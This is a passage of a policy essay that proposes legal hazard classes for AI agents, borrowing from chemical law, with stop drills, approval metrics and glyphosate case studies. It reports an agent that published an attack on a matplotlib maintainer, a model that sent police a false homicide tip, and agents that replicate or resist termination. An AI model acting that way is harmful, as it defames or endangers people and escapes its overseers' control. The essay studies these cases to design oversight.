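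More recent tests of other kinds of work give very different success rates. The best agent in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* passed 45.9% of 122 long professional tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A regulator can't use a success rate from one benchmark in E[R], because it won't describe the jobs a particular agent does. Records of actual income and spending are better evidence, and a deployment without these records should be classified by its balance and spending powers.

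### Copies and removals

The paper's condition for persistence concerns a lineage, meaning an agent together with its copies and their copies:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working instances come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people or platforms remove them. If λ_spawn is higher, the lineage tends to grow even while individual instances disappear.

Comparing how fast instances of an agent appear with how fast people remove them (λ_takedown) is a sensible way to think about an outbreak. But it is a poor criterion for a hazard class, because λ_takedown depends on how hard people are trying. If ten inspectors can remove instances faster than they appear and five can't, then halving the number of inspectors makes the agent "persistent" even though the agent hasn't changed. A hazard criterion should describe the agent itself, just as chemists measure a substance's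 half-life without including clean-up efforts. The condition is also too easy to meet when nobody is removing instances, since any program that makes a single copy then qualifies.

Chance matters too when there are few instances. Suppose each instance, at random, produces an average of three copies a month and faces removal at an average rate of two a month. In the standard mathematical model of births and deaths, the probability that a lineage starting from one instance eventually dies out is λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn, or two-thirds. For a lineage starting from ten, it is two-thirds raised to the tenth power, which is less than 2%. So whether an agent with these rates is likely to die out depends on how many instances exist when the authorities start counting.

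The best-known real example is Spore.fun, the platform where agents issue digital tokens and create new agents. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may produce two "children" once the total value of its tokens reaches a threshold, then $500,000, and token holders vote on what the children will be like. λ_spawn on Spore.fun therefore depends on the price of a speculative token and on human votes.

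Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied Spore.fun as an experiment in artificial evolution. Over only five generations, some agents survived and others went extinct under real market pressure. Agents took advantage of how the platform worked, and descendants behaved differently from one another. But the run did not produce open-ended evolution, the continuing emergence of new forms that artificial-life researchers look for. Qu and colleagues add that most agents of this kind are fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually joke tokens known as meme coins. Spore.fun is good evidence that people will build and pay for agents that reproduce, but much weaker evidence that such agents could survive if the buyers lost interest.

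### Timing a stop order

A stop drill avoids most of these problems because it measures what happens after one defined event. The measure that follows is an illustration, loosely modelled on half-life, and does not come from any statute or paper. The principal orders the whole deployment to stop, and an inspector counts the instances still running at set times:

S(t) = N(t) ÷ N(0)

N(0) is the number of instances running when the principal gives the order. N(t) is the number running after time t, including any copies created since the order. S(t) is therefore the share still running, and it can exceed 100% if the agent makes new copies faster than the old ones stop. The results for five imaginary deployments might look like this:

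| Deployment | Instances at the start | 1 minute | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent on an office cloud account | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Customer-service agent | 200 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Customer-service agent with one forgotten copy | 200 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Agent on hosts that nobody can shut down | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent that keeps copying itself | 10 | 90% | 120% | 200% | 600% |

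A literal half-life is a poor measure of persistence for agents because it overlooks the forgotten copy. More than half of the customer-service agents stop within a minute, so the deployment would score very well even though one copy is still answering customers a month later. Half-life works for chemicals because every molecule has roughly the same chance of breaking down, and the last few hardly matter. But the last copy of an agent may have the company's passwords and be able to start others.

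A cut-off should therefore depend on when the last instance stops. For example, a deployment could go into category 2 if anything is still running after an hour, and into category 1 if anything is still running after a day or if the number of instances rises above the starting number. The first two deployments in the table would be unclassified, and the other three would be in category 1. The hour and the day are placeholders, and a regulator would need results from a few hundred real drills before choosing the times. It would probably find that most ordinary software either stops in seconds or keeps running until somebody works out whom to contact.

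OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job that stopped completely in that time would show 0% at the one-minute check. However, the figure covers only model output, while S(t) counts anything the agent has left running, such as a script that keeps sending emails from a queue after the model has stopped. The figure also applies to systems that OpenAI controls, so it would be less reassuring once an agent had reached somebody else's computers, as in the company's July 2026 incident. It shows what a well-equipped operator can do on its own machines, and regulators need not require the same of an ordinary business such as a plumbing company.

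The rules for the drill matter as much as the cut-offs. The clock should start when the principal sends the order, because otherwise a company could gain time by routing it through a slow department. The inspector also needs a way to find copies that the company doesn't know about. One option is to watch the agent's accounts afterwards, since a payment or message sent after the last known instance has stopped means that something is still running. This won't find a copy that stays silent and spends nothing, so a result of 0% means only that the inspector found no surviving copies.

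### Having a capacity and using it

The drill records what an agent did on one occasion, but a hazard class should describe what it could do, which can be very different. During the first phase of Project Vend, someone offered the agent, Claude, $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant discounts, and expected better instructions and tools to fix many of its failures. An agent that loses money may therefore already have most of what it needs to make a profit.

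Self-replication evaluations try to measure the capacity directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines self-replication as putting a complete, working copy onto another machine without human supervision. The February 2026 edition added a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination. A model that passes such a test can generally copy itself when testers provide the opportunity. The result doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, or that an ordinary customer's agent would have the necessary permissions.

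Simulations give mixed evidence about what agents do unprompted. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a simple world where they used up energy and died when it ran out. Nobody programmed them to survive, but they reproduced when resources were plentiful, and agents based on several models killed others for resources. In another simulation, described in Fortune (2026), a society of agents based on GPT-5-mini lasted only seven days because the agents neglected their own survival. These results are a poor basis for a legal category, both because they are mixed and because reproducing in a game, where it is one of the permitted moves, is much easier than renting a server.

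The law should classify deployments by their capacity to persist and fund themselves, much as chemical law classifies substances, because an operator can replace a well-behaved model overnight and the new model will have the same permissions. An inspector could check whether the deployment can rent servers, start copies or spend money without approval. If it can, the drill should be run with those powers switched on. Evidence that a model tends to resist shutdown could move a deployment into a more serious category, but evidence of good behaviour shouldn't remove it from the class.

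This approach covers many agents, and a critic could object that it treats every agent with a company credit card as one that might evade shutdown. An agent that has stopped promptly in twenty drills has earned some trust, and that record can justify less frequent drills without changing the agent's classification.

### Where false positives would fall

Backup systems would be the most common false positives for persistence. When a database server fails, for example, a standby copy takes over. Cloud services also start extra copies of a program when demand rises, so an online shop satisfies λ_spawn > λ_takedown whenever it gets busy. A careless drill would classify both as persistent. If an inspector shuts down one server, the backup system will start another, as it is designed to do after a breakdown.

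The drill should therefore use the operator's documented procedure for shutting down the whole system. A well-run backup system will stop, because its owners sometimes need to retire it. A system with no such procedure, or with one that takes a week, should be classified even if it's just an old payroll program. Stored copies that aren't running shouldn't count unless something can restart them automatically.

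Trading software is the obvious false positive for a self-funding criterion. A program that makes $5,000 a day and costs $300 to run satisfies Qu and colleagues' inequality. So does a vending machine with no AI that takes in more than its electricity costs. But these systems usually don't control the money. The trading firm receives the profits and pays the bills, and it could stop paying at any time. Neither system would meet the 90-day test as long as a person approves the payments. Project Vend's agent would also be outside the class, even in a profitable week.

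The test would classify a trading program as self-funding if its profits go into the account that automatically pays its cloud bill. A drafter could exclude deployments whose principal can freeze the account within a day and demonstrate this in a drill. That would exempt most ordinary businesses, but an agent that holds the only keys to its own wallet would still count as self-funding.

Some very simple programs would be classified correctly but pose little danger. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a blockchain program that copies itself, which its creators ran on a test network in 2022. They wanted to create artificial agents that live for themselves rather than serve as tools for people. If the class is defined without regard to intelligence, there is no obvious reason to exclude such a program, but a statute could exempt deployments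 that control less than a small sum of money.

A false positive can also do harm before anyone assigns a category, through the drill itself. Stopping a trading program midday could leave a firm holding shares it had meant to sell, and stopping a hospital's system could hurt a patient. In those cases the inspector should accept a drill on an identical copy with the same permissions, even though the agent may be able to tell that it is being tested.

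## Setting criteria for publishing and acting unattended

Publishing and acting unattended are harder to test than persistence or self-funding because both depend on whether a person was paying attention. An inspector can test persistence by timing how long an agent runs, and self-funding by checking bank statements.

Publishing also needs a broad definition, because an agent that never posts online can still email a customer's employer or report a neighbour to the tax office. A statute could define publishing as sending any statement outside the principal's organisation when no person has approved that specific statement. This covers public posts, messages to third parties and submissions to authorities. The definition should exclude answers to people who have chosen to talk to the agent and routine notices that the recipient signed up for, such as delivery updates, because including them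 would bring nearly every online shop into the class.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh described the roughly 1,100-word post in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and several follow-ups.

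The author was an agent named MJ Rathbun, running on a program called OpenClaw. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published the operator's explanation. The operator had given the agent its own accounts, told it to fix bugs in scientific software and asked it to blog often about its work. The agent used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

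GitHub's records show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. According to The Shamblog, it published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. The operator then kept it running for another six days.

By the operator's account, the agent had both properties, since it could post to the open web without approval and worked for long periods with hardly any supervision. That account is impossible to verify. Working through the night is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't prove that nobody was watching. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. In the last two cases, a rule on unapproved publishing would not apply. Shambaugh would have an ordinary complaint against a person, but that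 person would still have to be identified.

A rule could have required the operator to approve each post and keep a record of each approval. It might not have prevented this post. After the backlash, the operator's only response was to tell the agent to act "more professional", and the post stayed up even after the agent published an apology. But the operator could not have claimed ignorance of a post they had approved, and the record would have been much better evidence than Shambaugh's odds.

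### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case comes from a developer's own testing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip through the page's form.

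Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's October 9 report. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, adding that it recalled someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in the test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it.

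Here too the agent was publishing and acting unattended. The tip landed in a spam folder, so a measure based only on audience would not count it as publishing. But if a detective had believed the tip, it could have cast suspicion on an innocent person. Submissions to authorities should therefore count as publishing no matter how few people read them.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms altogether. The model therefore had to predict each submission's consequences to judge whether it was destructive, and it predicted badly or not at all. A rule against submitting any form without approval requires no such prediction, and ordinary software can enforce it by blocking the request.

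Such a rule would have required a person to approve the tip, or Anthropic to run the test on copies of websites. A daily review of the logs would not have prevented the tip, but Anthropic could have withdrawn it on July 19. The police called the actual delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. A statute that applied only to agents on sale would not have covered this deployment, which was only a test.

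### Scales for acting unattended

Several groups have proposed scales of autonomy that a drafter could borrow. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines five levels. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. At levels 1 and 2 the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and at level 5 it decides and acts with minimal human intervention.

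This scale is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves liability from the person in the car to the company behind the software once the car is driving itself. Interface would similarly move liability towards an agent's developers as the user loses control. It acknowledges that the levels are hard to put into practice. In the brief's summary, for example, responsibility starts to shift to developers at level 3, but a later passage leaves it with the user.

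The principle, if applied mechanically, would also favour people who chose to give up control, such as MJ Rathbun's operator. Interface anticipates this and wants users to stay responsible for deciding to deploy a highly autonomous agent and for overseeing it.

The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems has a simpler scale of "action autonomy", with four degrees. A system with no action autonomy only makes recommendations. One with low autonomy acts if a person agrees, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes the action, and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement. The difference between low and medium matters in practice because a medium-autonomy system will still act if the employee overseeing it falls asleep, while a low-autonomy system will wait for approval.

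Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

Cihon and colleagues' *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025) proposes a way to score an agent without running it. An assessor reads the code that connects the model to its tools, then scores the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Code inspection is cheaper than a live test and can't send anyone a false tip. In the Philadelphia case, an inspector could presumably have seen beforehand that the model could submit a web form without any check.

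But an agent's behaviour can change without anyone editing its code. OpenClaw agents read a plain-text file describing their personality, and the default version includes an instruction to update it. MJ Rathbun's file contained the line "Don't stand down", and the operator didn't know when it had appeared. Such edits might make an inspection of an agent's instructions out of date within a day, but an inspection of its permissions would still be valid, because its power to post doesn't depend on its personality.

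The scales differ most in what an inspector has to look at. The last column of the table shows a weakness they share, using an example in which a person approves every action of an agent without reading it.

| Scale | What it grades | Likely result with unread approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | breadth of tasks, control and access to tools | level 4 or lower |
| OECD | whether a person must agree or can veto | low action autonomy |
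| Feng and colleagues | the user's role | approver, the fourth of five levels |
| Cihon and colleagues | impact and oversight, from the code | credit for oversight, because the code contains an approval step |

These results correctly describe the system's design, but a regulator who wants to know whether anyone is actually supervising it also has to look at the people.

### Illustrative cut-offs

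The figures below are illustrations and come from no statute or study.

| Measure | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing: outside recipients the agent can message privately without approval | more than 20 a day | more than 1,000 a day |
| Publishing: public posts, or submissions to an authority, without approval | no separate limit | any |
| Acting unattended: longest time between human checks | over 1 hour | over 24 hours |
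| Acting unattended: share of irreversible actions that a person approves beforehand | below 90% | below 50% |

An agent meets the publishing criterion if it crosses either limit. The audience figure applies to private messages because an operator can count and cap them, whereas nobody can predict the audience for a public post. Shambaugh saw little reason to expect the attack to go viral, but it did, so a cut-off based on the blog's usual readership would probably have missed it.

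A deployment would count as acting unattended only if it crossed both limits in a column. An agent that tidies files overnight shouldn't be in the class if someone approves every permanent deletion, however long it runs. "Irreversible" would mean that the principal can't undo the action alone, quickly and at little cost. Sending money to a stranger would qualify, and so would sending a message, because the sender can't make the recipient forget it. The same action would therefore put some agents in both classes, which seems right for the police tip. That deployment would be in category 1 for both properties, because no one approved the action and 72 days passed before anyone noticed.

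Frequent checks on an unattended agent mainly limit how long a mistake continues. An hourly check would probably have found the attack on Shambaugh within an hour of its publication, but people might already have read it by then. Of the two measures for acting unattended, only approval beforehand could have stopped it.

In the Anthropic study described earlier, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work in Claude Code was just over 45 minutes in January 2026, so a one-hour limit would then have affected at most about one stretch of work in a thousand. But those figures are almost a year old, and they describe a programming tool whose user is often at the keyboard. They are weak evidence about agents that people set up to run by themselves, such as MJ Rathbun, which ran for 59 hours in February 2026.

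The approval share is the easiest measure to manipulate. It is:

approval share = irreversible actions that a person approved beforehand ÷ all irreversible actions

Suppose an agent makes 100 payments in a month and a person approves 40 of them. The share is 40%, in the category 1 range. The company then has the agent make 900 extra payments of one cent each, and someone approves them all. The share rises to 940 out of 1,000, or 94%, which takes the deployment out of the class, although the same 60 payments still go out unapproved. A regulator could calculate the share separately for each type and size of action, or limit the number of unapproved actions. An absolute limit is harder to evade this way, but it would be stricter on a bank than on a plumber.

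### When approval is only nominal

The agent MJ Rathbun reported comments to its operator and received replies of five to ten words, so a log of the conversation might show a person checking in several times a day. A rule that counted those messages as checks would classify the deployment as supervised. A check should count only if the person sees what the agent has done since the last check and can stop it.

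Approvals can fail in the same way. The employee who clicks "approve all" on 500 messages of 200 words each would need 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to read them at 250 words a minute. If the log shows that the employee opened the queue and cleared it in ten minutes, there was time to read only 12 messages, so the approval share recorded as 100% is really at most 2.4%.

An inspector could use that arithmetic to reject impossible approvals, but a company could get around it by leaving the queue open all day. A better test would be to plant messages with obvious errors in the queue, block them from going out, and count how many the approver stops. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. The regulator could then adjust the approval share:

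effective share = approval share × share of planted errors that the approver stops

If every action needs the employee's approval and the employee stops 5 of 20 planted errors, the effective share is 25%. This is a rough measure because 20 errors is a small sample. With a cut-off of 90%, the employee would have to stop 18 of the 20. Someone who catches 95% of errors in the long run would still fail about one drill in thirteen by chance, so a single failure should lead to a second drill before the classification changes.

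Some nominal supervisors don't realise that they are supervising. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A drill would expose this too, and for a small business it would probably be more useful than a written policy that names the owner as "human in the loop".

### China's three kinds of decision

China has already published a policy that divides an agent's decisions by how much human involvement they need. On May 8, 2026, its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

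Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that require a user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may take autonomously. Users keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed what users have authorised. These categories resemble the OECD's scale but apply to individual decisions, which is more useful to a drafter than giving the whole agent a single level. For example, one agent could choose a delivery slot by itself, ask before paying, and have no power to sign a contract.

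However, the Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in each group or set any cut-offs. Under point 11, how closely an agent is overseen depends on where people use it and its potential impact, not on the three groups. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on company self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

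In the terms of chemical law, point 6 is close to a hazard criterion, while point 11 is about risk. Regulators have good reason to consider the sector, since an unapproved decision in a hospital can do more damage than one in a video game. But the matplotlib agent wrote code for free software, and the model in Philadelphia was doing odd jobs on random web pages. Neither was obviously working in a sensitive sector, even though one of the pages belonged to the police. Sector-based oversight depends on what an agent is for, and an agent that can publish may affect people unconnected to that purpose.

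The Opinions do not appear to have become binding in July, although some reports say they did. The translated text contains no effective date or penalties, and many of its points are instructions for agencies to study, explore or encourage something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines". *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) describes the Opinions as one of two "binding regulations" that China activated on July 15, but its byline calls Nair a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI wrote the article.

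A different set of rules, the interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and conversation, took effect on July 15, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) and the law firm Latham & Watkins. The industry ministry and the other two agencies behind the Opinions also helped issue these measures, which may explain the confusion. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records guidance dated July 1 for organisations that deploy AI agents.

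The Opinions still matter because Chinese agencies and local governments will probably draw on them when they write detailed rules. But no company is yet known to have had to change an agent because it put a decision in the wrong group. Drafters elsewhere can borrow the idea of the three groups, though there is no evidence so far of how well they work as law.

### The free-speech objection

Of the four properties, publishing raises the most serious constitutional problem. A person who sets up an agent to write about local politics is arguably speaking through it, as people have long spoken through printing presses and mailing software. Requiring approval before each post may look like requiring a licence to publish, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that restrain speech before it appears. In 1995 the Supreme Court also struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.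 The First Amendment protects submissions to authorities too, because it covers the right to petition the government.

The Chinese Opinions partly support this objection. Under point 5, agents' behaviour should comply with "mainstream societal values", and a later point encourages platforms to develop agents for "public opinion guidance". A government that can decide which agents may publish might add criteria beyond whether someone read the post.

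The best reply is to write a rule that applies regardless of content. An agent that praises the mayor and one that attacks the mayor would be in the same category if both can post without approval. A useful precedent is the American law that since 1991 has banned most automated calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured one kind of message, but left the general ban in place. The law protects people from calls they didn't agree to receive, so it is a better precedent for limits on mass messaging than for limits on a blog that readers choose to visit.

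A publishing rule also leaves the operator free to say anything the agent would have said. MJ Rathbun's operator could have read the attack and posted it, and would then have been answerable for it under ordinary defamation law. That kind of accountability worked elsewhere in the same episode. When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack, it published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. A person had used the tool, so a rule on unapproved publishing might not have helped, but the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and readers knew whom to blame. The Shamblog contrasts this with an agent that nobody could trace, and calls for rules on operator liability and ownership.

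Requiring agents to have a named owner could endanger some operators. The police could use a public register to identify a dissident whose agent republishes censored news. The law could let operators stay anonymous to readers while their hosts keep their names on record, available only to a court. This would protect operators reasonably well in countries with independent courts, but very little elsewhere.

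Prior approval is also impractical for some useful publishing. An earthquake warning, for example, would come too late if an editor had to approve each one first. A person could instead approve a template in advance, provided the agent can fill in only the place, time and magnitude. Free-form writing would not qualify, since the approver can't know what it will contain.

These replies work better for some duties than others. Requiring a person to approve a tip to the police is a small burden, and many official forms already ask for a signature. Keeping a log and having someone who can take a post down are also small burdens. Requiring approval for every public post by every hobbyist's agent is much harder to defend, especially since most of those posts will harm nobody. Category 1 for publishing should therefore not automatically require prior approval. A legislature could require it only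 for submissions to authorities and for agents that also act unattended, and accept that some attacks like the one on Shambaugh will appear before anyone can stop them.

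## Deciding who classifies and what evidence counts

Two regulators can apply the same written criteria to the same agent and classify it differently if they accept different evidence or weigh it differently. Chemical regulators have disagreed in this way for over a decade about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup.

### Glyphosate and cancer

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. In 2017 the Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) decided that the evidence didn't justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. The committee reached the same conclusion in a second opinion, which it adopted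 by consensus (ECHA, 2022).

| | IARC | EFSA | ECHA's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Is it safe enough to approve as a pesticide? | Does it meet CLP's criteria for a hazard class? |
| What it assessed | glyphosate and weedkillers that contain it | mainly glyphosate itself | glyphosate itself |
| Studies it used | publicly available ones | published studies and unpublished company studies | published studies and unpublished company studies |

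The common claim that IARC assessed hazard and EFSA assessed risk can't fully explain the disagreement, because ECHA's committee also assesses hazard alone and still disagreed with IARC. IARC does grade only the strength of the evidence, and GreenFacts notes IARC's warning that a person's actual chance of cancer depends on exposure. The legal criteria don't explain much either, because CLP's definition of "sufficient" animal evidence closely follows IARC's, and a substance that meets it normally goes into category 1B.

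The choice of studies mattered more. For each review, IARC appoints a new group of experts, who work for about 12 months and finish with an eight-day meeting, according to *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*. The glyphosate group could use some company studies because government agencies had published summaries of them, but EFSA had the full reports and several further studies. IARC also gave weight to tests on commercial weedkillers. Those tests are good evidence about what farmers spray but weaker evidence about glyphosate itself, because the other ingredients may also do damage.

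The bodies also read the same animal data differently. In one study, 4 of the 50 male mice on the highest dose developed a cancer of the blood vessels, while none of the 150 on lower doses or no dose did. If the dose made no difference, a gap this large between the highest-dose group and the 50 untreated mice would arise about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. In a test for a rising trend across all four groups, the probability is below 0.1%. IARC relied on trends like this one. The German authority that drafted EFSA's assessment at first relied mainly on comparisons between pairs of groups. It later accepted that several trends were significant, but doubted that glyphosate had caused the tumours, partly because they didn't appear consistently across studies.

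Both readings are defensible. Checking 20 kinds of tumour at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, so it is reasonable to ask for consistency. But a rare effect may be missing from some groups of 50 mice.

The human evidence was inconclusive. IARC found "limited evidence in humans", based on a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, as quoted in *EPA and Other Regulators’ Assessments of IARC*, a page from Bayer, which now owns Roundup's maker, Monsanto. A 2018 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no such link overall.

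Critics complained that ECHA's committee had dismissed too much evidence. ECHA (2022) replied in a July letter that the members had weighed all the evidence, and that their expertise in applying CLP's criteria mattered even more than their knowledge of toxicology. That may be right for a legal classification, but it also means the choice of experts can affect the answer.

### Hidden authors and late rulings

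Most of the unpublished studies came from companies that sell glyphosate. An EFSA spokesman said in Alberta Farmer Express' *Scientists take sides* that a study's sponsor is irrelevant if the study is well designed, carried out and reported. This is a fair way to judge a single study, but it doesn't help with studies a company never submits. Outsiders also could not check the full reports. In 2019 the EU's General Court overturned EFSA's refusals to release more of the glyphosate studies, in the two cases EUbusiness lists. Since March 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission before the work begins. EFSA can treat an application as invalid if it leaves out one of these studies without a good reason.

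Hidden authorship is another problem. A 2000 review article by Gary Williams and two colleagues found glyphosate safe, and regulators and scientists cited it for years. Emails that emerged in court in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without being named as authors. The journal retracted it in December 2025, but its editor stressed that the retraction was not a judgment on whether glyphosate causes cancer. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the journal should reverse its decision. As of June, another publisher was investigating two more glyphosate papers, whose authors deny any ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

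The retraction probably won't change any classification by itself, since regulators have the underlying studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told The New Lede that its next assessment would not rely on the retracted article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). More worryingly, a 2019 study for members of the European Parliament found that the German authority had copied about half of its chapters on published health research from the manufacturers' application without attribution. The authority replied that it was normal to adopt passages it agreed with. Even if that is normal, a reader could not tell which judgements were the authority's own.

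European courts have since dealt mainly with procedure. In December 2022 the Commission extended glyphosate's approval because EFSA had not finished its review. This was the fourth extension, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In November 2025 the EU General Court ruled against the Commission in *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission*. GGSC (2025), the law firm for the environmental foundation that brought the case, says the judges objected to "automatic and systematic" extensions. The Commission must check whether the applicant helped cause the delay, for example by submitting incomplete data.

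The Commission had already renewed the approval for ten years in November 2023. A separate challenge to that renewal still had no ruling on 30 October 2026, six months after the hearing, as one of the claimants reported in Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026). In September the foundation sued the Commission again, for failing to act on the 2025 judgment, according to APA-OTS's *Glyphosat* (2026).

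A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because Roundup carried no cancer warning. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. The EPA had approved the label without a warning, and federal law bars states from requiring a different one. A state can still ban the product.

Under the American ruling, a regulator's decision that no warning is needed can stop a jury from deciding otherwise. A statute on agents should therefore specify whether an official finding of "not persistent" protects an operator from lawsuits. If it does, the protection shouldn't cover an operator who withheld evidence.

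### D5 and the importance of the legal question

Authorities also disagreed about decamethylcyclopentasiloxane (D5), a silicone liquid used in some hair conditioners. The Canadian government first concluded that D5 could harm the environment. Manufacturers objected, and in 2011 an independent Board of Review found that D5 posed no danger. The board accepted that D5 exceeded the legal limit for persistence, but concluded that it did not become more concentrated at each step up the food chain. In 2018 the EU identified D5 as very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), and has since restricted its use in cosmetics.

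The board and the EU had much of the same data. In a laboratory test, D5 reached a concentration in fish about 7,000 times that in the water, above the cut-off of 5,000 that both jurisdictions use. The board gave more weight to field studies in which predators carried less D5 than their prey. The EU had some newer field data, including from a Norwegian lake where the concentration rose up the food chain, and considered the field evidence too mixed to outweigh the fish test. For BCPS, the chemical described earlier, the EU gave field evidence more weight than a low result in fish.

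The test method therefore contributed to the disagreement, but the legal standard was probably the main cause. The Canadian standard was whether D5 was entering the environment in amounts that could do harm. The EU's vPvB class requires no evidence of harm, so D5 could qualify even if the board was right that it was harmless at existing levels.

The same split could easily occur with agents. Suppose an agent keeps running for three days after a stop order but sends and spends nothing. A regulator who has to show harm would leave it alone, while one who applies the illustrative stop drill would put it in category 1. A drafter who wants the second result should state that inspectors need no evidence of harm, and specify whether a laboratory result or a drill on the live deployment prevails when the two conflict.

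### When suppliers classify their own products

Suppliers, rather than committees, make most chemical classifications in the EU. Each supplier notifies ECHA of its classification, and ECHA publishes it in an inventory covering well over 100,000 substances. Suppliers of the same substance are supposed to try to agree, but the inventory contains many conflicting entries.

Some of these conflicts are legitimate. A petroleum solvent, for example, may avoid classification as a carcinogen if it contains less than 0.1% benzene, so two suppliers whose solvents contain different amounts of benzene can classify them differently and both be right. Other conflicts arise because a company used old data, misread a study or never updated its entry. The overall rate of conflict understates how often suppliers disagree when they can, because a substance with only one supplier can't have conflicting entries.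 If 60 of 100 substances had a single supplier and 20 of the other 40 had conflicting classifications, the overall rate would be 20%, but suppliers would disagree about half of the substances on which disagreement was possible.

The EU's 2024 revision of CLP keeps self-classification but makes it easier to check. A supplier must give a reason if its classification is milder than the most severe one in the inventory, or if it introduces a more severe one. Suppliers must update their entries within six months of deciding to change a classification, and the inventory will normally show their names. Suppliers can still disagree, but a company may be less willing to leave out a hazard if customers can see that its competitors declare it.

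A register of agents could work the same way. If 40 companies run the same invoicing agent in the same standard set-up and 38 put it in a category for publishing, the other two should have to explain why they did not. They may have a good reason, such as keeping an approval step that the others switched off. The register would be much less useful for one-off deployments, because there would be nothing to compare them with.

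### "No data, no market" in practice

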